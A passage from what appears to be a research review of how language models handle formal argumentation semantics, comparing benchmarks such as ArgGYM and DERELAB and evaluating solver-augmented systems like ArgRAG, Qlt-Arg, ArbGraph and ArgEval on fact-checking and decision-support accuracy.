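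Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 57.5% of these problems and earned 93.6 in partial credit, so its failed answers still scored about 85 on average. Its success rate was exactly 57.5% at low, medium and high effort, even though extra effort raised its score on the task about other semantics from 67.5% to 98.3%. DeepSeek solved 73.3% of these problems under weakest link but only 28.3% under last link, the reverse of its overall pattern.

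Ordinary mistakes should become rarer when a model reasons for longer, so Gemini's constant score suggests that its answers differ systematically from the expected ones. The model may misunderstand one kind of attack, or it may interpret the instructions differently than their writers intended. The second solver can't settle this, because it confirmed only the status of each claim, not the list of places where support fails. For now, the 57.5% score is weak evidence that the model can't trace objections and replies.

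### Richer structure and the two link methods

Every model in the table did worse on the later levels, which have longer derivations, more branches and more interacting attackers. On the labelling task, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 72.5% in the first five levels to 10.0% in the last five, while its partial credit fell only from 95.1 to 84.5. Once the researchers accounted for these structural features, level number had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. Models would probably have the same trouble with long inputs that contain many interacting documents, whatever the subject.

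Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored 21 points lower under weakest link than under last link. Weakest link is harder to compute, but Modgil and Prakken recommend it for reasoning about facts. A model that resolves factual conflicts between documents would therefore need the method on which these models score lower.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of problems, because the researchers generated separate theories for the two methods. In one task, the model must add preferences to obtain a required result, and no model solved more than 26.7% of these problems under weakest link. But that task makes up only a twelfth of the benchmark, so it can explain at most about 8 points of Gemini's 21-point gap.

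The researchers made a fairer comparison on the labelling task by keeping each theory fixed and changing only the method, using a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On 60 theories written for weakest link, it solved 16.7% under weakest link and 26.7% under last link. On 60 written for last link, it solved 20.0% under weakest link and 23.3% under last link, a difference that could easily be chance. The model did better under last link on both sets, but the gaps were much smaller than in the overall scores.

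Another matched pair of tasks shows how much a test's rules can affect scores. In both, the model must overturn an accepted claim and get its opposite accepted, but one version also lets the model add strict rules, which makes a shorter solution possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 86.7% of the ordinary version and 60.0% of the version that allows new strict rules, while Qwen3.5-9B improved from 20.8% to 44.2%. An answer fails if it is more than twice as long as the shortest known solution, so the version with the shorter solution has a lower length limit. Some of Gemini's failures there may be answers that would have passed in the ordinary version.

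### Training on the solver's verdicts

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on newly generated problems, rewarding it based on the solver's verdict. They tested it on 1,440 new problems and several established tests in ordinary language.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, all twelve tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six tasks that change the theory | 24.4% | 80.0% |
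| Six analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| BoardgameQA | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| LogicNMR | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| δ-NLI | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| LogicBench | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Multi-LogiEval | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| Belief-R | 49.9% | 49.6% |

The model's score rose from 6.2% to 38.4% on levels 13 to 15, which were beyond anything in its training, so it did not just memorise the kinds of problem it had practised. But this was a single training run on one model.

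Most of the gain came from the tasks that change the theory. A model can solve these with any addition that works, whether or not it is true. In one problem, two invented strict rules are enough to overturn the target claim. This skill helps show what would change a verdict, but someone reading documents mostly needs analysis, and the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the analysis tasks. It scored higher overall on the original benchmark than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (52.7% against 45.0%), but lower on the analysis tasks, where DeepSeek averaged about 46%.

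Reward also can't teach a model something it never gets right by chance. The model earned a reward on only 1 of 2,480 attempts at adding preferences under weakest link, and it solved none of those problems in the final test.

The gains on problems in ordinary language were small. BoardgameQA and LogicNMR most resemble the training problems because they state their rules and exceptions outright. The untrained model already scored above 92% on both, so it had little room to improve. On BoardgameQA, where the model resolves contradictions by ranking the sources, scores rose by 4.4 points on the problems with the longest reasoning. But accuracy fell by 6.3 points on LogicBench's questions about priority, so training on explicit preferences did not reliably help with priorities in general.

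The lack of any gain on Belief-R is weaker evidence than it seems. In ASPIC+, as under AGM, a literal reading of the premises gives no reason to change the answer. The premise that the student will study late if the library stays open is just another rule supporting the conclusion that she will, and it attacks nothing. A model that applied the formalism correctly would therefore keep its conclusion and be marked wrong, unless it also recognised the unstated objection that the library might close.

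### Computing on request and following unprompted

A model could label every argument in a graph correctly when asked and still ignore the same attacks when reading documents. To follow the semantics without being asked, it would have to notice which texts are relevant to one another, decide which attacks succeed, work out which arguments are acceptable, and base its answer on the result. Li and colleagues test only whether models can work out which arguments are acceptable. Most of *ArgGYM* tests this and whether models can decide which attacks succeed, with the premises, rules and preferences already written out.

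There is fairly good evidence that models can work out acceptable arguments when asked to. Small models can learn to compute grounded labellings for argumentation frameworks of modest size, and the best model in *ArgGYM* solves most problems that also require building the arguments. Developers who need an exact result can pass the computation to a solver, so the steps before it matter more in practice.

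*ArgGYM* comes closest to those earlier steps in its translation task. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 99.2% of these problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 67.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 22.5%. But the descriptions come from templates that identify the premises, rules and preferences, and the prompt also gives the labels that some of the claims should receive. With ordinary text, such as a library notice that undercuts a web page, the model would have to identify that relation itself.

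*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks on natural prose from 33 existing datasets. In several, the model must judge whether one passage attacks or supports another, a judgement it needs to draw the graph. No task requires it to work out which arguments are acceptable once the graph is complete. DeepSeek-R1-32B, given no examples, averaged an F1 score of only 0.352 on the tasks of finding arguments and their relations. That average also covers tasks in which the model must mark the exact boundaries of an argument, so it doesn't measure how well the model recognises attacks.

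No experiment here presents the same conflict both as a list of attacks and as ordinary documents, which would directly measure the difference. In a related test, *DERELAB* gives models default rules about things with invented names, then adds new facts one at a time within a single conversation. After each fact, the model answers whether a conclusion holds and then whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

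When a new fact defeated a conclusion the models had just accepted, they could usually identify the objection when asked about it but usually failed to revise their answer correctly. In these cases, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the new facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

This separation is less clear because the order of the questions affected the results. When the question about the fact's effect came first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on it fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Much of the models' apparent understanding of the objection therefore depended on answering the question about the conclusion first. GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only 2% of the conversations in which the correct answer changed, so it may often have changed its answer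 late rather than not at all.

Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its current answer than on facts that defeated it. Extended reasoning reduced this gap to less than one point. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a gap of 67 points on the same questions, though it had almost none on questions about which properties a category passes down to its members.

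## Whether adding an argumentation solver improves answers

A solver can apply the semantics, but a language model usually has to supply the arguments and attacks. The useful test therefore compares the whole system with the same model reading the same documents without a solver.

### The common design

Han and colleagues find the same four steps in existing systems:

1. A language model builds the arguments and decides which ones attack or support which.
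2. The system scores or ranks the arguments.
3. The solver computes which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is.
4. The system turns this result into an answer, either by a fixed rule or by passing it back to a language model.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLMs, which use no documents. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and gives its confidence in each. A deeper version also writes an argument for and against each of those two arguments. The DF-QuAD formula then computes the claim's strength, and the system accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

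ArgRAG, the system that assessed the coffee claim, takes its arguments from retrieved passages. LLM-ASPIC+ (Fang et al., 2025) extracts rules and preferences from a text, computes the grounded extension, and gives it to a model that writes the answer. ArgCheck (Chen et al., EMNLP 2026) takes a similar approach to fact-checking and ranks the evidence by its source. Han et al. built Qlt-Arg for retrieved documents and Qnt-Arg for debates.

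| System | Arguments | Scores or ranks | Semantics | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLMs | written by the model | the model's confidence | DF-QuAD | threshold |
| ArgRAG | retrieved passages | 0.5 for all | quadratic energy | threshold |
| LLM-ASPIC+ | rules found in the text | preferences found in the text | grounded | language model |
| ArgCheck | collected evidence | ranking of sources | grounded | language model |
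| Qlt-Arg | retrieved passages | credibility scores from a model | grounded | language model |
| Qnt-Arg | written from each debater's viewpoint | scores from models | weighted DF-QuAD | threshold |

BoardgameQA suits a system like LLM-ASPIC+, but a small model does so well on it without a solver that adding one could improve its answers only slightly. Han and colleagues tested neither LLM-ASPIC+ nor ArgCheck. Qlt-Arg uses its solver in much the same way as ArgCheck, so its results are the closest evidence on ArgCheck's design.

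### Arguments that a model writes itself

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on true-or-false claims about common misconceptions, multi-step general knowledge and medicine, with 500 claims in each set. They used seven models on all three sets and GPT-4o on the medical set only. The table shows each method's average over the 22 results, with the shallow version used for ArgLLMs.

| Method | Average accuracy |
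|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67.3% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 66.4% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 68.9% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's own confidence | 66.7% |

When the claim's score starts at 0.5, only the written arguments can change it, and accuracy is about six points lower than with a direct question. Starting from the model's own confidence recovers most of that loss. But the confidence score alone is almost as accurate (66.4%), so the arguments seem to add very little accuracy.

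An example from Freedman and colleagues shows how much the starting score can matter. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the supporting argument has a strength of 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The paper reports 0.75, which fits a starting score of about 0.71. If so, the arguments added only about 0.04.

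Combining several models may work better. In *MArgE* (2025), argument trees built from several models' outputs outperformed single models, ArgLLMs and unstructured debates between models. The comparison with unstructured debates is the most informative because they also use several models, which can help even without a formal semantics.

Han and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions, such as which side won over more of the audience. ArgLLMs scored 64.6–65.7%, compared with 74.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering directly and 78.4% for Qnt-Arg. Qnt-Arg writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint, scores an argument separately from its relevance, and starts from the verdict of a second model, Perplexity Decider, a decision model that returns scores for preset answers instead of writing text.

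Perplexity Decider alone scored 77.0%, so the arguments added 1.4 points, or about 31 correct answers. All of that net gain came from cases where Perplexity Decider was less than 80% confident. When it was more confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

The same experiment is fairly good evidence that computing the semantics can help. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the complete Qnt-Arg graph, with its scores and Perplexity Decider's verdict, and asked it to judge the outcome. It scored 75.1%, 3.3 points below the formula's result on the same graph. However, DeepSeek answered with its reasoning mode off, and the tasks involve predicting who persuaded an audience or a court, which is different from finding out which of two documents is true.

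### ArgRAG's gains and losses

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, and RAGuard, a set of political claims with evidence from Reddit. The table gives the PubHealth results with ten retrieved passages.

| Model | No documents | Ordinary RAG | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 73.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 72.2% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 67.0% | 89.8% |

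On PubHealth, ArgRAG beat ordinary RAG by 10 to 23 points, but beat the models without documents by only 1 to 6. Most of its advantage over ordinary RAG there therefore comes from avoiding the harm the documents did. On RAGuard, it beat the models without documents by 4 to 8 points.

Some of that protection does not need argumentation. ArgRAG first discards passages that the model labels irrelevant, and if none remain, it asks the model to answer without documents. The PubHealth passages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably had nothing useful on many of the claims. Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures do not separate the cases that the solver decided from those in which the model answered alone. Neither telling GPT-4.1 mini to ignore irrelevant passages (65.4%) nor asking it to reason step by step (64.7%) produced the same benefit.

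Han and colleagues obtained the opposite result on three other fact-checking sets. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, CONFACT, which pairs questions with conflicting evidence from sources of differing credibility. The others are AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web, and DeepFact-Bench, for which Han and colleagues searched the web themselves. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for five retrieved passages and the second for ten.

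| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without documents | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary RAG | 76.9 / 78.2% | 76.5 / 78.0% | 84.4 / 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 / 68.7% | 63.5 / 62.3% | 81.0 / 79.5% |
| ArgRAG with scores from a model | 69.1 / 69.0% | 68.0 / 65.8% | 82.5 / 80.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 79.1 / 80.3% | 75.9 / 77.9% | 81.0 / 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only when it rejects evidence | 77.1 / 78.4% | 78.0 / 80.5% | 87.5 / 84.0% |

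ArgRAG did worse than ordinary RAG on all three sets, and worse than DeepSeek without documents. Judging from the percentages, CONFACT has about 611 questions and the other two sets have about 200 each, so the gap of about three points on DeepFact-Bench could be due to chance. The gaps of 8 to 16 points on the other sets are too large to be explained by chance.

The two studies share no models or datasets, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the result. In the baselines, retrieved documents lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on PubHealth by 17 points, but they raised DeepSeek's on AVeriTeC by about 9 and made little difference on the other two datasets. These results suggest that ArgRAG may help a model that is easily distracted by misleading passages and hurt one that uses retrieved passages well, because it replaces the model's judgment with a formula.

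That formula uses very little of what the passages contain. Zhu and colleagues also tested a reduced version without links between passages. With every starting score at 0.5, this version is a majority vote in which the claim reaches 0.5, and so counts as true, exactly when at least as many passages support it as contradict it. It still beat the models without documents. Adding the links raised accuracy further, especially on RAGuard. But if the model links every agreeing pair of passages as supporting and every opposing pair as contradictory, the larger side still wins. ArgRAG can therefore depart from the majority only when some links are missing or inconsistent, or when someone changes the starting scores. A model reading the passages directly can detect, for example, that four of them copy one press release or that one contains the original data.

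### What the solver adds in Qlt-Arg

In Qlt-Arg, the language model, DeepSeek, makes the final decision. DeepSeek first labels which pairs of passages contradict each other, and a decision model called Jev supplies the credibility scores that determine which passage attacks which. The solver then computes the grounded extension. DeepSeek receives all the passages, their scores and a list of those the solver accepted, and then answers.

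Han and colleagues tested the scores and the list separately on CONFACT, with ten passages.

| Information added to the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.23% |
| Credibility scores | 78.52% |
| Acceptance labels | 76.72% |
| Both | 80.33% |

The scores alone led to about one more correct answer, the labels alone to about ten fewer, and the two together to about twelve more. Han and colleagues conclude that both are needed. That is plausible, since a list of accepted passages doesn't explain why they should be trusted. But twelve answers out of about 610 could also be chance, and if the solver's verdicts were very informative, they should have helped on their own.

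The solver often rejected no passages. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained all of them for 73% of the CONFACT questions, 82% of the AVeriTeC claims and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench claims. Han and colleagues therefore made a filtered version, which uses Qlt-Arg only when the solver rejects at least one passage and otherwise uses ordinary RAG. The filtered version beat ordinary RAG in all six comparisons, though by only one question in each of the two on CONFACT.

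On CONFACT with ten passages, Qlt-Arg got about twelve more questions right than ordinary RAG when used on every question, but only one more when filtered. Assuming both versions drew on the same set of answers, about eleven of those twelve came from questions on which the solver rejected nothing. The labels may still have had some effect on those questions by indicating that there was no serious conflict, but they could not have shown the model which passage to believe.

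Han and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which Qlt-Arg beat Jev by 8.5 points on the questions where the solver rejected something and by 2.5 points on the rest. But Jev is a different model from DeepSeek, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver.

The results on the other two sets favour the solver more. With ten passages, it rejected something for about 36 AVeriTeC claims and 13 DeepFact-Bench claims. Among these, Qlt-Arg got five more AVeriTeC claims and two more DeepFact-Bench claims right than ordinary RAG. Including CONFACT, where it got one more right, the total gain is eight correct answers in about 213 cases where the solver rejected something. This is encouraging but too small to settle whether the solver improves answers.

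The experiment also can't help anyone choose a semantics, because Qlt-Arg's graphs have no cycles and all of Dung's semantics give the same result on such graphs. Another useful baseline would reject every passage that a more credible one contradicts. This differs from the grounded extension only when reinstatement occurs. Suppose a passage with a score of 0.9 contradicts one with 0.6, which contradicts one with 0.3. The grounded extension keeps the first and the third, while the simpler rule keeps only the first. Without that baseline, any gain might come entirely from the credibility scores and contradiction labels rather than from the theory of acceptance.

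### Where the errors enter

Errors can enter the graph when a model labels the links, when it scores the passages, and when someone decides what counts as one argument.

Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ArbGraph*, checked by hand how accurately their system labels links between claims. On 200 pairs of short claims, it correctly identified 69 of 72 supporting pairs, 49 of 51 contradictory pairs and 74 of 77 unrelated pairs, or 96% overall. But a graph of ten passages has 45 pairs, so if each label has an independent 96% chance of being right, only about one such graph in six is free of errors.

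False links are a particular danger when real contradictions are rare. Suppose that 20 passages contain five contradictory pairs and 185 unrelated ones. At the measured rate, the system would wrongly link about seven of the unrelated pairs, more than the five real contradictions. That rate was also measured on single claims, and whole passages are probably harder to label.

One error can change an answer. If the model misses the fact that notice D withdraws notice C, the solver will accept C, reject the web page, and report that the library closes at 5. A false contradiction can also change the answer. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the retrieved documents mention that the United States joined the East Asia Summit in 2011 and that its president skipped the 2017 meeting. These facts are compatible, but ordinary RAG treated them as a conflict and concluded that the United States was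 not a member.

ArgRAG and Qlt-Arg would have trouble with the library's notices even if every label were reasonable. ArgRAG first checks whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and a notice that gives no closing time might well count as irrelevant. If the notice is kept, ArgRAG makes its conflict with the web page mutual, so the outdated page weakens the notice that identifies it as outdated. In Qlt-Arg, notices C and D might receive equal scores because both come from the library, and the solver would then accept both C and D, even though D withdraws C. If C scored slightly higher, it would defeat D. ASPIC+ can represent this case properly because the direction of an undercutting attack depends on the content of the text.

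Credibility scores are another weak point. Zhu and colleagues found that using the search engine's relevance scores as starting strengths worked worse than giving every passage 0.5. Jev's scores were more useful, improving ArgRAG in all six of Han and colleagues' comparisons, but ArgRAG still did worse than ordinary RAG in each. In Qlt-Arg, a small error in a score can have a large effect, because a lead of 0.01 produces the same attack as a lead of 0.5.

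In one CONFACT example, scoring passages individually led to the correct answer. The question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. Ordinary RAG answered yes. The retrieved passages included a news headline about a burn and the body of the same report, which attributed the tear to vomiting. Jev scored the body 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline, and DeepSeek then correctly answered no. A system that rated only the publisher would have given both passages the same score and found no attack.

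The size of an argument also matters. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a passage in ArgRAG may contain several arguments, some of which may contradict each other. Qlt-Arg leaves out pairs whose relation is mixed. If the library's guide and web page give the same telephone number but different hours, the model might label the pair as mixed, and the solver would then accept both. Such omissions may partly explain why the solver so often kept every passage.

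### Arbitration without Dung's semantics

ArbGraph avoids the problem of mixed passages by splitting documents into single claims. It removes claims that are unrelated to the question, merges duplicates, and labels the remaining links as support or contradiction. It then settles the contradictions in rounds:

1. It selects the three contradictions in which both claims are most credible and most evenly matched.
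2. A language model reads each pair, together with the claims that support either side, and picks a winner or reports that the evidence is insufficient.
3. The winner's log-odds of being true rise by 0.8 and the loser's fall by 0.8.
4. After the last round, ArbGraph passes on every claim with a credibility of at least 0.3 to the model that writes the answer.

A claim that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.31 after one loss, which keeps it in, and to 0.17 after two, which removes it.

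This procedure guarantees neither of the conditions that make a set admissible. If the model finds the evidence insufficient, both sides of a contradiction can stay above 0.3, so the surviving claims need not be conflict-free. A claim can also survive without any reply to an objection. Nor does the procedure ensure reinstatement. If notice C defeats the web page's claim and notice D then removes C, the web page's claim keeps its penalty, because the procedure never reverses an earlier result. However, the language model can use the content of the claims when it picks a winner, including details that a graph of attacks does not contain.

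Niu and colleagues tested ArbGraph on long answers to LongFact questions and measured the share of reference facts each answer included. With Qwen3-4B, ArbGraph scored 83.3%, against 63.5% for ordinary RAG and 79.2% for the best alternative, which searches through many lines of reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 84.9%, 64.6% and 81.7%. On a second test, RAGChecker, ArbGraph reduced the share of unsupported or incorrect statements from 51.4% to 33.3% with Qwen3-4B.

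Much of the gain seems to come from the links between claims. Removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's score on LongFact to 66.1%, and settling contradictions in a single step instead of several rounds lowered it to 72.2%. This supports resolving conflicts before writing the answer, but it does not favour any formal semantics. The natural next experiment, which Niu and colleagues did not run, would be to apply a grounded or preferred solver to ArbGraph's graph and compare the answers. Their results also measure how complete and well supported long answers are, so they are not comparable with the accuracy figures for ArgRAG and Qlt-Arg.

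### Explanation and correction

A solver could be worth adding even if it left accuracy unchanged. In ArgLLMs and ArgRAG, a formula computes the answer from the graph, so a reader can trace exactly how the system got from its scores to its verdict. A model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to show how it reached its answer. However, both systems still use a language model to produce the scores and links, and nobody can trace that step in the same way.

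The graph reliably explains the answer only when the formula makes the decision. In Qlt-Arg, the language model sees the solver's verdict but may ignore it, so the graph may not explain the answer. On the fact-checking sets, Qlt-Arg is more accurate, but ArgRAG offers the better explanation.

The other advantage is contestability: a user can dispute part of the reasoning with a predictable effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that in ArgLLMs, raising the score of an argument that favours a claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases it. An argument favours the claim if the path between them contains an even number of attacks. With DF-QuAD, the change may have no effect, while quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the property. In one of their examples, an ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious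 argument it had scored 0.9, and lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. The proof covers trees, in which each argument has only one path to the claim, whereas a passage in ArgRAG can affect the claim by several paths.

A correction in ArgLLMs applies to only one claim, so the system may repeat the mistake on the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni address this with ArgEval, a system they present in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. ArgEval builds a reusable graph of arguments for each possible decision, labels each argument with the conditions under which it applies, and removes the arguments that do not fit the case. A correction to the shared graph therefore applies to every later case that meets the same conditions.

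ArgEval was tested on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped write and review the rules that supplied the correct answers. The best of 16 versions matched 88.2% of those answers, compared with 86.3% for the same model without argumentation, and used about a sixth as many tokens. But only two of the 16 versions beat the model they were built on, and the worst matched 44.3%.

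Dejl and colleagues then corrected one version after looking at a single patient. They adjusted some scores in the graph for one radiotherapy treatment and clarified the descriptions of two patient characteristics that affect surgery. Across all the patients, the share of matching labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about the same as the model achieved without argumentation. This shows that a correction based on one case can improve the results for others. The invented patients made that easier because they differed only in age, sex, general fitness, tumour location and one genetic marker, so many of them shared the same problem.

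The measure also exaggerates some improvements. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match "recommended", scores from 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe recommended", and scores from 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label. For the patient the researchers examined, the correction lowered the score for surgery from 0.51 to 0.02, which is a real change of advice. It lowered the score for radiotherapy only from 0.51 to 0.50, but this also turned a mismatch into a match. A separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments rose much less, from 0.965 to 0.978.

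The researchers chose these corrections themselves, and Freedman and colleagues left testing with people to future work. Neither study measured how often a doctor or another user would find the faulty argument, or how often a mistaken correction to a shared graph would make the advice worse for later patients.
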